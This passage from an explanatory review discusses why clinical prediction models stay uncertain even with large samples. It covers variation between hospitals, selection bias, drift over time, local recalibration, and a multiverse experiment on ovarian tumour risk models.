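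The mix of patients also affects how well a model ranks them, because similar patients are harder to tell apart. Van Calster and colleagues cite a test of 104 cardiovascular models on clinical trial participants, who tend to resemble each other. The median C statistic was 0.76 in the data used to build the models and 0.64 in the trials. Adjusting for the narrower mix raised the trial median to 0.68, so the mix explained about a third of the drop.

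The effects of the predictors can differ as well. In *Developing more generalizable prediction models from pooled studies*, de Jong, Moons and colleagues (2021) fitted the same logistic regression for deep vein thrombosis separately to 11 diagnostic studies with 10,014 patients in total. The three predictors were a history of cancer, recent surgery, and a difference of at least 3 cm in circumference between the calves. A history of cancer multiplied the odds of a clot by 1.3 in one study and by 5.4 in another. Chance explains part of that gap, since some of the studies were small.

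Treatment practice is one possible reason for such differences. Recent surgery will be a weaker sign of a clot where surgeons give blood thinners to everybody after an operation than where they give them to few patients.

### The risk in a new hospital

Statisticians describe these differences with a random-effects model, which treats hospitals as a sample from a larger group of hospitals. For a patient with predictor values x in hospital h, the log-odds are

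L = xβ + u_h

where u_h is the amount by which the hospital's log-odds differ from the average. The model assumes that these amounts follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation τ (tau). Each coefficient in β can vary between hospitals in the same way, with a τ of its own.

The simplest case is a single kind of patient, whose risk in the average hospital is p. Researchers have n of these patients, spread evenly over K hospitals, and want to predict the risk in a hospital outside their data. They face three separate errors. The new hospital differs from the average hospital, with variance τ². The K hospitals in the data may be unusual as a group, which adds τ²/K. And chance affects which patients have the outcome, which adds 1/(n p(1 − p)), as in the earlier formula for logistic regression. The errors are independent, so the variances add up:

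Var = τ² + τ²/K + 1/(n p(1 − p))

Extra patients shrink only the last term. The middle term shrinks only with extra hospitals, so the number of hospitals is a separate sample size. Nothing shrinks τ², the part of the spread that remains however many patients of the same kind the researchers add.

The prediction interval is the range that will probably contain the risk in a new hospital. With unlimited patients in unlimited hospitals, it extends 1.96τ on either side of the average log-odds. If the average risk is 10% and τ is 0.4, the interval for the log-odds is −2.20 ± 0.78, so the risk in the new hospital is probably between about 5% and 20%.

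Researchers also have to estimate τ from only K hospitals. De Jong and colleagues' formula allows for this by replacing 1.96 with a larger multiplier, 3.18 for five hospitals and 2.31 for ten. The table gives the resulting intervals when the average risk is 10% and the estimate of τ is 0.4.

| Hospitals | 1,000 patients in total | 100,000 patients in total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% to 32% | 3% to 31% |
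| 10 | 4% to 23% | 4% to 23% |
| 50 | 5% to 20% | 5% to 20% |

Increasing the number of patients a hundredfold makes almost no difference. The table makes the small samples look better than they are, though, because 1,000 patients in 50 hospitals means about two outcomes per hospital, too few to estimate τ well. De Jong and colleagues warn that no current method estimates τ reliably with fewer than ten hospitals, or when some hospitals are small or the outcome is rare.

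τ cannot be estimated from one hospital's data. If 10% of 100,000 patients there have the outcome, the usual 95% interval runs from 9.8% to 10.2%, which is correct for that hospital. If other sources show that τ is 0.4, the interval for another hospital is about 3.5% to 25%. This is wider than the floor of 5% to 20% because the hospital that supplied the data may itself be unusual.

In the thrombosis data, the average risk for a patient with none of the three signs was 10%. The 95% interval for that average ran from about 7% to 14%, but the prediction interval for a new setting ran from 3.5% to 27%. That width corresponds to a τ of about 0.5, so the 0.4 in the example is not too large. The prediction interval applies only if the new hospital resembles the ones in the data. The data come from eleven studies of patients whose doctors suspected a clot, so they can't support a prediction for,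 say, a screening programme.

### Leaving out one hospital at a time

Researchers with data from several hospitals can estimate how well a model performs in other hospitals before anyone uses it. In internal-external cross-validation, they build the model on all the hospitals but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat until each hospital has been left out once. They then combine the results and calculate a prediction interval for the model's performance in a new hospital.

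De Jong and colleagues did this with the 11 thrombosis studies. On average the model was almost perfectly calibrated, with a calibration slope of 1.00 and an average correction to the log-odds of only 0.03 in the left-out studies. But the corrections for individual studies were large. Patients with an estimate of 10% would have had a risk of about 24% in one study and about 4% in another. In a new setting, their risk could be anywhere from 3% to 28%.

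The other example in the paper concerns atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and uses 10,873 patients in 20 cohorts, simulated to resemble a real international collection. When the researchers chose predictors for the best average performance, the AUROC averaged 0.62, with a prediction interval from 0.46 to 0.75, so the model might rank patients worse than guessing in some new cohorts. Choosing predictors for consistent performance instead narrowed the interval to between 0.51 and 0.65 but lowered the average to 0.58. The predictors were weak, so this is a harder case than most published models face.

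Testing a model on hospitals left out of its development can give very different results from bootstrapping. *Development of a nomogram for identifying prevalent medication discrepancy* reports a model for errors in the medication lists of 328 dialysis patients at four centres. After 1,000 bootstrap samples, the corrected AUROC was 0.70 and the calibration slope 0.87. When the researchers tested on left-out centres, the AUROC fell to 0.60 and the slope to 0.36. Each centre had only 70 to 100 patients, so the gap reflects chance as well as real differences between centres.

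Other recent studies found much less variation. In *Stage-driven mortality and clinical risk stratification among lung cancer patients*, which covers 1,782 patients at four hospitals in Dhaka, the AUROC fell only from 0.769 to 0.753 when the researchers left out each hospital in turn. *Perinatal risk assessment in pregnancies complicated by early‐onset fetal growth restriction* reports that ranking and calibration slope were consistent across Dutch hospitals, but the average level of risk varied, mainly because of one small hospital. Results from four hospitals in one city are weak evidence about a hospital in another country, and by the rule of ten hospitals none of these three studies can measure τ.

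In a larger test, researchers applied a model for the risk of death among hospital patients with COVID-19 to 24 cohorts from 16 countries. Van Calster and colleagues report that an average of 65 patients died for every 100 deaths the model predicted, with a prediction interval for a new cohort of 23 to 189. The model could therefore overestimate deaths fourfold in one cohort and underestimate them by almost half in another.

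From such results, Van Calster and colleagues conclude that no model is ever finally validated, because each test shows only how the model performed in one place and period. They object to journals that require one "external validation" of every new model, partly because researchers may pick a setting that makes the model look good. They concede that good results in tens of varied, recent settings would be important and reassuring. The formula is consistent with both points. Testing in more hospitals gives a better estimate of τ, and if τ is small, users have good reason to trust the model in a new hospital. Once τ is known to be large, further tests only confirm that the model needs adjusting.

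Geographic distance is a poor guide to where a model will work. SCORE2 was developed for Europe and estimates the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. *Validation of the European SCORE2 algorithm* (Maung, Trichia and colleagues, 2026) tested it on one cohort in Mexico and one in Portugal. It was well calibrated in Mexico, apart from slightly overestimating risk for people in the higher-risk categories, and it overestimated their risk more substantially in Portugal. OHDSI's *Temporal External Validation and External Validation* (2026) applies the four versions of QRISK to health databases in several countries and to later periods. Comparing successive versions of one model can separate the effect of its age from that of its place of origin.

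### Can hospital characteristics explain the differences?

One objection to treating τ as a floor is that hospitals don't differ at random. A cancer centre has more malignant tumours than a general hospital for well-understood reasons, and a model can include hospital type as a predictor. This would lower the floor, because τ would then cover only the remaining differences.

Accounting for hospital characteristics can, in principle, reduce this uncertainty. If they explain half of the variance between hospitals, a τ of 0.4 falls to 0.28, and the interval around 10% narrows from 5%–20% to 6%–16%. Halving τ requires characteristics that explain three-quarters of the variance. Researchers also have to estimate the effects of these characteristics by comparing hospitals, so the relevant sample size is again the number of hospitals.

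SCORE2 already works this way. *Race and Ethnicity in Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction for Multiethnic Populations* describes how its developers sorted European countries into four risk groups by cardiovascular death rate and calibrated the model separately for each group. The Asia-Pacific version does the same for that region. Even so, SCORE2's estimates for the Portuguese cohort were too high.

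The ovarian tumour model ADNEX is a closer test because its predictors include the type of centre, along with age and ultrasound findings. *Clustered flexible calibration plots for binary outcomes using random effects modeling* (Barreñada, De Cock Campo and colleagues, 2025) uses test data from 2,489 patients at 17 hospitals, combined into 14 groups. The share of malignant tumours ranged from 16% to 72% between groups. Before any predictors were included, differences between hospitals accounted for 15% of the variance in log-odds, or a τ of about 0.76 on the usual definition.

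ADNEX explains part of this variation, since its average risk estimate ranged from 10% to 53% across hospitals. But an earlier analysis of the same data found important differences in calibration between hospitals, even though the model already included centre type. Centre type has only two categories, and a more detailed description of hospitals might explain more of the variation.

Patient characteristics can also explain some of the differences between hospitals, but adding them gave mixed results in the thrombosis data. De Jong and colleagues added further predictors, including the D-dimer blood test, which detects fragments of dissolved clots. The average AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.81 and the calibration slope varied less between studies, but the average level of risk varied more. For a patient with an estimate of 10%, the range of risk in a new setting widened from 3%–28% to about 2.5%–30%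 with the predictors that gave the best average performance. This may be partly because the studies measured D-dimer by different methods.

So far, then, measured characteristics have reduced the differences between hospitals without removing them.

### Large samples of the wrong patients

The random-effects model describes hospitals that differ by chance. A dataset can also be unrepresentative in a systematic way, for example when sicker patients are more likely to enter it. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the resulting error. Suppose a population has N people, of whom a dataset contains n, a fraction f = n/N. The difference between the average in the dataset and the average in the population is

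error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The first factor, ρ, is the correlation, across the whole population, between having the outcome and being in the dataset. It measures the quality of the data. In a random sample, ρ is close to zero, typically about 1/√N, because selection does not depend on the outcome. The middle factor depends only on the fraction of the population in the dataset and is zero when the dataset contains everybody. The last factor, σ, is the standard deviation of the outcome in the population. The identity is algebraic and assumes only that the recorded values are correct.

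Meng's example is the 2016 presidential election in the United States. He imagined that polls had collected the voting intentions of 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. From a large election survey, he estimated that ρ for supporting Donald Trump was about −0.005. Such a correlation arises if 0.95% of Trump's supporters and 1.05% of everybody else answer the polls. With a true support of 50%, σ is 0.5, and the error is

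0.005 × √(0.99/0.01) × 0.5 = 0.025

or 2.5 percentage points. A random sample of 400 people has a standard error of the same size, so the 2.3 million answers carry as much information as 400 random ones. The usual formula, which ignores selection, would give a margin of error of about 0.07 points. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

Suppose a million people have a certain condition and 10% of them develop a complication. A database contains 200,000 of these people, including 22% of those with the complication and 19.8% of those without it. The complication rate in the database is then 11%. The correlation ρ between being in the database and having the complication is only 0.017, but the 200,000 records estimate the rate about as accurately as a random sample of 900 people.

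A prediction model can correct for some selection bias. If the database contains too many older patients but the model includes age, the selection does not bias predictions within each age group. Predictions are still biased if, among patients with the same predictor values, those with the outcome are more likely to enter the data. Reweighting the patients is also common, but Meng shows that errors in the weights usually leave the correlation between inclusion in the data and the outcome (ρ) far larger than in a random sample.

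Nobody can calculate ρ from the dataset alone, because it contains no information about the people outside it. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) estimates ρ for surveys by comparing them with outside benchmark figures, which may also contain errors. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to an analysis that used Meng's framework, objects that the framework leaves out every survey error except biased selection, and that ρ can change without a change in selection. A database's 11% might likewise come from over-diagnosis rather than selection. The reply also argues that a biased survey can still be good for tracking trends. These are sound objections to using ρ as a general score for data quality, but they don't affect the main result, that a small selection bias outweighs an enormous n.

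The fraction f of the population that a dataset covers matters more than its size n. Meng compares a survey of 1% of a population, with a 60% response rate, to administrative records covering 80%. The records are more accurate unless their ρ is more than 26 times as large as the survey's. A hospital's own records cover almost all of its past patients, so f is close to 1 for that population, but they don't include the patients it will treat next year.

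### Drift

Drift is the change in a population, its care or its measurements over time. EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, was applied to 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the average predicted risk was 5.6%. By the end, 2.8% died and the average predicted risk was 7.6%. Patients had become older and had more risk factors, which raised the predictions, while surgery and aftercare had improved. The C statistic, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so a hospital that checked only the ranking would have missed the drift.

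The choice of modelling method offers little protection against drift. Van Calster and colleagues describe models for acute kidney injury built on 2003 data from US veterans' hospitals and tested on patients up to 2012. The rate of injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, and logistic regression, random forests and neural networks all increasingly overestimated the risk. Drift can also make models underestimate risk. For older patients with pelvic fractures, *Explainable Multimodal Machine Learning Predicts 90-Day Treatment Failure in Older Patients* reports that treatment failed in 25.9% of cases in 2021, while the average estimate was 20.4%.

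When a population changes over time, adding patients can make an estimate worse, because the extra patients come from earlier years. Suppose a hospital treats 500 patients a year, the current risk is 10%, and the risk has been falling by 4% a year, as Pate and colleagues found for cardiovascular disease in England. The hospital estimates the risk as the proportion of its patients from the last few years who had the outcome.

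| Years of records | Patients | Bias from old records | Standard error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.2 points | 1.4 points | 1.4 points |
| 3 | 1,500 | 0.6 points | 0.8 points | 1.0 points |
| 10 | 5,000 | 2.3 points | 0.5 points | 2.3 points |

Three years of records give the best estimate for next year, and ten years give a worse estimate than one year. If the hospital includes the calendar year as a predictor, as Pate and colleagues did, it can use all ten years, but the estimate then depends on the trend continuing.

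### Local data

Patients from the new hospital itself do reduce the spread that τ causes. If the hospital has m patients of the same kind, and the average across other hospitals is well established, the two sources together give

Var = 1 / (1/τ² + m p(1 − p))

With a τ of 0.4 and a risk of 10%, data from other hospitals provide as much information as 1/(0.16 × 0.09), or about 69, local patients. If the local rate is also 10%, the interval narrows from 5%–20% without local data to 6%–16% with 100 local patients, 8%–13% with 500 and 9%–11% with 2,000. For larger m, the square-root rule applies again, but only to the number of local patients.

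De Jong and colleagues list four ways to use local data, in order of how much they change the model: adjust only the constant term, rescale all the coefficients by one common factor, re-estimate every coefficient, or add new predictors. Each step corrects more kinds of error but requires estimating more quantities from the same patients. With 500 local patients and an average risk of 12%, adjusting the constant gives a standard error of about 1.5 points for a typical patient. The plain regression that gave the 58-year-old woman her 12% has a constant and six linear predictors. Re-estimating all seven coefficients gives a standard error of about 3.9 points, because the typical effective sample size falls to 500/7, or 71.

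In the thrombosis data, the constant varied between studies more than any coefficient did, so the simplest correction, adjusting the constant, would remove much of the error. If the developers centred the predictors on their averages, a hospital can do this without patient records by working out the constant from how often the outcome occurs among its patients.

Checking a model locally takes more patients than adjusting its constant. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 patients with the outcome (or without it, if that group is smaller). With a risk of 10%, this means 1,000 to 2,000 patients, which the hospital with 500 patients a year would need two to four years to collect. The population may drift during that time. Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues (2022) observe in *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*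 that developers and users often neither evaluate models properly in specific settings nor update them.

Updating a model becomes harder once doctors act on its estimates. Suppose a model correctly gives a group of patients a 20% risk of a clot, and doctors respond with a drug that halves it. The records will then show a 10% rate, and the model will seem to overestimate the risk by a factor of two. A hospital that recalibrated it to 10% might stop giving the drug, and the rate would return to 20%. Van Calster and colleagues point out that nobody observes what would have happened without the intervention, so more local records would not be enough to tell which figure is right. The hospital would also need to record who received the drug and know how well it works.

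## All four sources measured together in ovarian tumour diagnosis

Most of the studies so far varied one or two sources of uncertainty, in different diseases and with different measures, so they don't show which source matters most for one patient. In an experiment posted in June 2025, Barreñada and colleagues varied all four. They trained tens of thousands of models on ovarian tumour data and used each one to estimate the risk of cancer in the same 100 women.

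These estimates help doctors decide where a woman is treated. According to *Validation of models to diagnose ovarian cancer*, a study that Barreñada and colleagues cite for their patient data, doctors can safely leave a benign-looking tumour in place and follow it up, or a local hospital can remove it if it causes symptoms. If doctors suspect cancer, the woman should go to a specialist cancer centre, where the prognosis is better. For that referral, the experiment uses a 10% threshold, which Ledger and colleagues trace to a consensus statement.

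### How the researchers built the models

The data came from 1,122 women who had surgery for an ovarian tumour in Leuven between 1999 and 2015. The researchers set aside 100 of them as the test patients throughout, leaving 1,022 for training. That is too few to study training samples of 10,000, so they used a program called synthpop, which learns how each variable is distributed and how it relates to the others, then generates artificial patients with the same patterns. They generated 100,000 artificial patients each from the Leuven records, the records of 1,048 women in Malmö and those of 1,131 women in Rome.

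Their preferred model was a logistic regression on the same six predictors used for the 58-year-old woman's 12% estimate, but with smooth curves for age, diameter, solid proportion and CA125. It has ten coefficients, for which the standard formula gives a minimum of 359 patients, so many researchers would accept a training sample of 400. CA125 was missing for 31% of the women, and the researchers estimated the missing values from the other five predictors.

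They then varied this recipe. The model variants were 27 regressions and six tree-based models. The regressions combined five ways of handling the four continuous predictors (a straight line, a split at the median, four equal groups and two kinds of smooth curve) with three rules for dropping weak predictors, and with or without a ridge penalty. There were 27 combinations rather than 30 because they did not use the penalty with one of the two kinds of curve. The tree-based models were random forests and boosted trees (XGBoost), each with two fixed settings and one tuned setting.

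The six data variants combined two ways of measuring the tumour, by diameter or by volume, with three ways of handling a missing CA125 value. These were estimating it from the other predictors, adding a marker that the value was missing, and replacing it with the median CA125 of women who had the same outcome. The population variants were the three hospitals.

This gives 33 × 6 × 3 = 594 scenarios. At each sample size (400, 2,000 and 10,000), the researchers trained every scenario on 100 random samples. This produced 59,400 models per sample size, each giving a risk estimate for every test patient. To measure one source, they varied it and kept everything else at the preferred setting.

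Each woman's estimates were summarised by the width of their 95% range and by decision uncertainty. A range with a width of 0.22 could run from 5% to 27%. Decision uncertainty is the share of models on the side of the 10% threshold with fewer models. If 88% of the models put a woman's risk at or above 10% and 12% put it below, her decision uncertainty is 12%. It is zero when all models fall on the same side and 50% when they split evenly.

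The decision uncertainty for a woman is the share q of models in the minority, which is lower than the chance that two models disagree about her. Two models picked at random disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), which lies between q and 2q. An average decision uncertainty of 11% therefore means that two random models would give conflicting advice for between 11% and 20% of the women.

### What each source contributed

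The table shows the average 95% range over the 100 test patients.

| Source varied | Models compared | n = 400 | n = 2,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation, logistic regression | 100 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Estimation, random forest | 100 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Estimation, boosted trees | 100 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Model, all variants | 33 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Model, regressions only | 27 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
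| Model, tree-based only | 6 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Data, logistic regression | 6 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Data, random forest | 6 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Data, boosted trees | 6 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Population, logistic regression | 3 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Population, random forest | 3 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Population, boosted trees | 3 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| All sources together | 59,400 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

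Logistic regression follows the square-root rule almost exactly. With five times as many patients, the range should shrink from 0.22 to 0.22/√5 = 0.098, and with 25 times as many, to 0.22/5 = 0.044. The ranges in the experiment were 0.10 and 0.04.

The range shrinks much more slowly for the tree-based methods. Between 400 and 10,000 patients, the square-root rule would have cut the range for random forests from 0.26 to 0.05, but the range fell only to 0.17. At that pace, halving the range would take about 16 times as many patients for boosted trees and almost 200 times as many for random forests. Part of the range may come from random steps in these methods. The researchers drew a new sample for every model, so they could not separate this effect from differences between samples.

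The other sources change little. Model uncertainty falls from 0.22 to 0.18, and data uncertainty for logistic regression from 0.11 to 0.09. Population uncertainty for logistic regression seems to fall more, from 0.15 to 0.11, but this is probably because the measurement includes some estimation uncertainty. Each hospital's model comes from its own sample, so three models built on 400 patients each would differ by chance even if the hospitals were identical. If the true range between hospitals were 0.11 at both sample sizes, chance would raise the measured range to about 0.14 with 400 patients and 0.12 with 2,000, close to the experiment's results.

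The effect on decisions follows the same pattern.

| Average decision uncertainty | n = 400 | n = 2,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation, logistic regression | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| Estimation, random forest | 10% | 7% | 6% |
| Estimation, boosted trees | 10% | 6% | 5% |
| Model, all variants | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| Data, logistic regression | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Population, logistic regression | 8% | 8% | 8% |
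| All sources together | 12% | 11% | 11% |

With large samples, the hospital has the largest effect of any single source. With three models, a woman's decision uncertainty can only be zero or one third, so an average of 8% means that one hospital's model disagreed with the other two for about a quarter of the women. However, with 10,000 patients, the three hospitals' logistic regressions ranked the test patients about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.93.

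The range of estimates also differed greatly between women, which the averages don't show. When all sources varied and samples held 10,000 patients, the narrowest range for any woman was 0.06 and the widest was 0.98, which covers nearly every possible estimate.

### How useful the models were for the group

The average AUROC across all 59,400 models was 0.92 with 400 patients and 0.93 with 2,000 or 10,000. A calibration index, which is 0 for perfect calibration and 1 at worst, averaged between 0.09 and 0.11. Sample size and modelling choices appear to matter little when judged only by these averages.

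The third measure, relative utility, gives a less reassuring picture. It compares a model with the simple rule of referring every woman, which scores 0, while a perfect model scores 1. The test group had 49 malignant and 51 benign tumours. Since a 10% threshold makes one missed cancer as bad as nine unnecessary referrals, the measure works out as

relative utility = (women spared a referral − 9 × cancers missed) / 51

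With 400 patients, the preferred model's median score was 0.05, and the worst of its 100 versions scored −0.61, clearly worse than referring everybody. With 10,000 patients, the median was 0.18 and the worst version scored 0.02, so every version was at least slightly useful. A score of 0.18 could mean that the model spared 27 women a referral and missed two cancers.

A larger sample therefore helped the group, although the AUROC barely reflected it. It did not protect against bad choices, since the lowest score across all scenarios was −2.2 with 400 patients and still −1.5 with 10,000. These scores are coarse, because one more missed cancer among the 49 lowers the score by 0.18, as much as the median benefit.

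### A floor near 0.4

The results make it possible to estimate the floor, the spread that extra patients of the same kind cannot remove. If the sources are independent, their variances add up. A 95% range is proportional to a standard deviation when the distributions have the same shape, so the squared ranges should add up as well:

(total range)² = (estimation range)² + (remaining range)²

The calculation uses the estimation range of the preferred logistic regression.

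| Patients in the training sample | Total range squared | Estimation range squared | Estimation share | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.212 | 0.048 | 23% | 0.40 |
| 2,000 | 0.168 | 0.010 | 6% | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 0.152 | 0.002 | 1% | 0.39 |

The range that remains after removing estimation uncertainty stays near 0.4 as the sample grows from 400 to 10,000 patients. Estimation uncertainty accounts for about a quarter of the square of the total range with 400 patients and about 1% with 10,000. Even with a million patients, the total range would not fall below about 0.39.

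This calculation is approximate. The estimates for a single woman must lie between 0 and 1, so their distribution is often lopsided, and the squared ranges then do not add up exactly. The table also squares the average range over 100 women, which differs from averaging their squared ranges. If one woman has a range of 0.1 and another 0.7, the square of the average is 0.16 but the average of the squares is 0.25.

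The result of the subtraction also depends on using logistic regression, because six of the 33 model variants are trees, whose estimation uncertainty in big samples is much larger than that of logistic regression. Weighting the three methods by their number of variants raises the estimation share at 10,000 patients from 1% to about 4% and leaves a range of 0.38.

The separate sources also don't add up to the total. With 10,000 patients, the squares of 0.04, 0.18, 0.09 and 0.11 sum to 0.054, and the square root of that sum gives a range of only 0.23, compared with the observed 0.39. Part of the gap arises because the experiment compared 100 models for estimation but only 33, six and three for the other sources, and the usual percentile calculation gives too narrow a 95% range when there are few models. For example, if the models from the three hospitals give a woman risks of 8%, 14% and 20%,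 the percentile range is 11.4 percentage points, but a normal distribution with the same standard deviation has a 95% range of 19 points. The figures for population and data uncertainty are therefore too small relative to the figure for estimation.

A rough correction for the number of models raises the combined range from 0.23 to about 0.3. Some of the remaining gap to the total comes from averaging over women, and some probably comes from choices that reinforce one another. The single-source figures keep every other choice at its preferred setting, while the total includes, for example, a deep tree trained in Rome on tumour volumes. The table doesn't show how much of the floor comes from each source.

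### Choices that a careful researcher would avoid

Whether 0.4 is a good measure of what medicine does not know depends partly on whether all 594 scenarios should be included. The experiment is a kind of multiverse analysis, in which researchers process the same data with many combinations of defensible choices and report all the results. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, warn that many such choices are not interchangeable, because one option may measure a variable worse than another, estimate a different effect or be less precise. They reserve the term "principled equivalence" for options that researchers have good reason to treat as equally sound, and recommend that analyses of uncertain cases be openly exploratory. *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)* (2026) repeats the advice of Girardi and colleagues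 to include only a small set of scientifically plausible models.

By this standard, many of the scenarios should not count equally. Twelve of the 33 model variants cut every continuous predictor into two or four groups, and Barreñada and colleagues themselves list unnecessary splitting into two among the practices that methodologists discourage. Two of the six data variants use the woman's outcome to fill in a missing CA125 value. Of the 594 scenarios, 21 × 4 × 3 = 252 include neither choice, so 58% include at least one. Dropping the tree-based models with fixed settings as well would leave 204.

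Filling in missing CA125 values with the median for each outcome is particularly harmful because the filled-in values carry information about the diagnosis. Suppose the median is 300 for women with a malignant tumour and 20 for the others (invented figures). Every woman in the training sample with a malignant tumour and no CA125 result then gets exactly 300, and a decision tree trained on enough patients can learn that exactly 300 means cancer. A doctor cannot fill in a new patient's missing value this way, because her diagnosis is not yet known.

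The results suggest that information about the outcome did reach the data of the test patients, 26 of whom had no CA125 result. The best AUROC of the random forests was 0.98 when the researchers varied only the data choices, compared with 0.95 when they varied only the training sample. The widest range for any one woman grew with more data, from 0.63 with 400 patients to 0.93 with 10,000 for random forests, and from 0.73 to 0.94 for boosted trees. It stayed near 0.6 for logistic regression, which cannot single out one exact value so easily. Trees that single out the filled-in values more reliably in larger samples would produce this pattern.

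If this is right, the experiment overstates the total range for about a quarter of the women. If it overstated each of their ranges by 20 percentage points, for example, it would overstate the average by about five points, and the corrected floor would be about 0.34 instead of 0.39.

There is a good argument for keeping poor choices in the experiment, though, because a patient's risk estimate comes from whichever model her hospital uses. In *The Enemies of Reliable and Useful Clinical Prediction Models*, a review that shares several authors with the experiment, van Calster, van Smeden and colleagues describe the state of applied prediction modelling as poor and say that many developers use suboptimal methods. The spread over all 594 scenarios is a fair measure of how much her estimated risk depends on who built the model. It overstates how much spread would remain if every developer followed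 good practice, and the published figures do not include a total for the sound scenarios alone.

The regression variants give some idea of that smaller figure. With 10,000 patients, the 27 regressions had an average range of 0.11, compared with 0.18 for all 33 model variants. Twelve of the 27 used the coarse groupings.

### Synthetic patients

The synthetic data reproduced most distributions and correlations well, but the proportion of solid tissue less perfectly. When the researchers fitted the preferred model to the whole real dataset and to the whole synthetic one, the coefficients were similar for papillary projections (2.05 and 2.22) and tumours on both ovaries (0.70 and 0.62). The curves for CA125 and diameter differed more. In the real data, risk rose with CA125 in nearly a straight line on the log-odds scale, while in the synthetic data it rose slowly at first and then steeply. For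 diameter it was the other way round.

Such differences matter because the synthetic Leuven hospital is based on only 1,022 real patients, which limits its accuracy. By the square-root rule, a logistic regression fitted to 1,022 patients has an average 95% range of about 0.22 × √(400/1,022) = 0.14. A model trained on 10,000 synthetic patients has a range of only 0.04, but this measures how closely it estimates the risks in the synthetic hospital. Those risks may themselves be several percentage points away from the risks in the real hospital.

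The same problem makes the hospitals look more different than they are. Chance differences between the samples of a thousand women each from Leuven, Malmö and Rome became permanent features of the three synthetic hospitals. Three models that differed only by this much chance error would have a range of about 0.06. The square of that range is about a quarter of the square of the population range, which was 0.11 at 10,000 patients. More real patients from each hospital would reduce this part, so it belongs with estimation uncertainty and not in the floor.

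The researchers repeated the experiment with real patients for samples of 400. The total range was again 0.46, and the estimation range for logistic regression was again 0.22. This supports using synthetic data at small sample sizes, but no similar check is possible for samples of 10,000 because the three hospitals did not have that many patients.

### Hospitals, test patients and the missing protocol

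Among the real patients used for training, 23% of the tumours in Malmö were malignant, 37% in Leuven and 51% in Rome. The predictors should account for some of this variation, because Rome had a higher median proportion of solid tissue than Malmö (38% against 9%) and a higher median CA125 (74 against 23 units per litre). The rest appears as a difference in the constant term between hospitals.

Barreñada and colleagues applied the models from Malmö and Rome to the Leuven women without recalibration. Adjusting the models to local patients, which is advisable when a hospital imports a model, would have narrowed the ranges. The hospitals' regressions ranked the test patients equally well, so much of their disagreement probably concerned the overall level of risk, which recalibration can correct. However, a 2023 review by some of the same researchers found that models are rarely updated to local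 settings, so the uncorrected ranges reflect usual practice.

The test group was also unusual in that 49 of its 100 women had a malignant tumour, compared with 37% of the other Leuven patients. Only about 1% of random draws would produce so many. The models still disagree, but this affects the calibration figures. With 10,000 patients, the preferred model trained on Leuven data had a calibration index between 0.10 and 0.13 in every sample, while at least one other hospital had a model with an index of 0.02. By chance, the test group may have resembled another hospital's patients more than Leuven's.

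The study also had no protocol fixing the variants before the analysis, and its results depend on which variants are included. Each scenario counts equally, and 27 of the 33 model variants are regressions, so the total mostly reflects differences between regressions. Including more tree-based models, or only two hospitals, would have given a different floor. Nothing suggests that the researchers chose the variants to get a large number, but there is no protocol to check the analysis against.

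### Reasons to think the spread is larger

Barreñada and colleagues argue that the experiment probably underestimates the uncertainty. They used the same six predictors throughout, although Pate and colleagues had found that changing only the predictors could shift individual estimates substantially. Their data came from three European hospitals, and they could vary only the measurements recorded there. They varied the tree-based models less than the regressions. They did not examine CA125 assays from different manufacturers, other definitions of malignancy or changes over time. The data include only women who had surgery, not those whose doctors chose to wait and follow up.

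The size of the ranges is also hard to generalise to other diseases. Malignant tumours were common among these women, and Barreñada and colleagues point out that rarer outcomes give narrower ranges, though a narrower range may still include the threshold. But ovarian tumour models have an unusually high AUROC, and the researchers suspect that predictions are more uncertain where models separate patients less well.

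These objections do not cancel out neatly, and their net effect cannot be calculated from the published figures. But the main finding, that other sources of uncertainty dominate in large samples, would hold even if the true floor were much lower than the measured one. The estimation range of logistic regression is about 0.22 × √(400/n). A floor of 0.2, half the measured one, would exceed this range in samples larger than about 500 patients, and a floor of 0.1 would exceed it above about 2,000. The finding is less secure at 400 patients, where a floor of 0.2 would be about the same size as the estimation range.

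In his 2026 lecture, Steyerberg, one of the researchers, put the conclusion more strongly and said that sources of uncertainty other than estimation do not decrease as the sample grows. The table shows a small decrease in most of them, but part of that decrease is estimation uncertainty that the design could not separate. He also thinks complete measurement is impossible because there are too many possible choices, and he calls for more case studies.

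### An earlier comparison with real patients

The 2023 study by Ledger and colleagues varied only the modelling method. It trained its models on nearly 6,000 women from 24 hospitals, more real patients than the 2025 experiment had for training, and used no synthetic patients or repeated samples. The two studies share two authors.

The gap between the highest and lowest of the six estimates was at least 5 percentage points for 95% of the women, at least 10 for 46%, at least 20 for 29% and at least 30 for 16%. The average gap is about 16 points if each gap is assigned the midpoint of its band, with 40 points for gaps of 30 or more. In the later experiment, the 33 model variants had an average 95% range of 18 points with 10,000 synthetic patients and 20 points with 2,000. The spread was similar in the earlier study's real data from many hospitals, although the two measures differ and the earlier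 study included a badly calibrated support vector machine.

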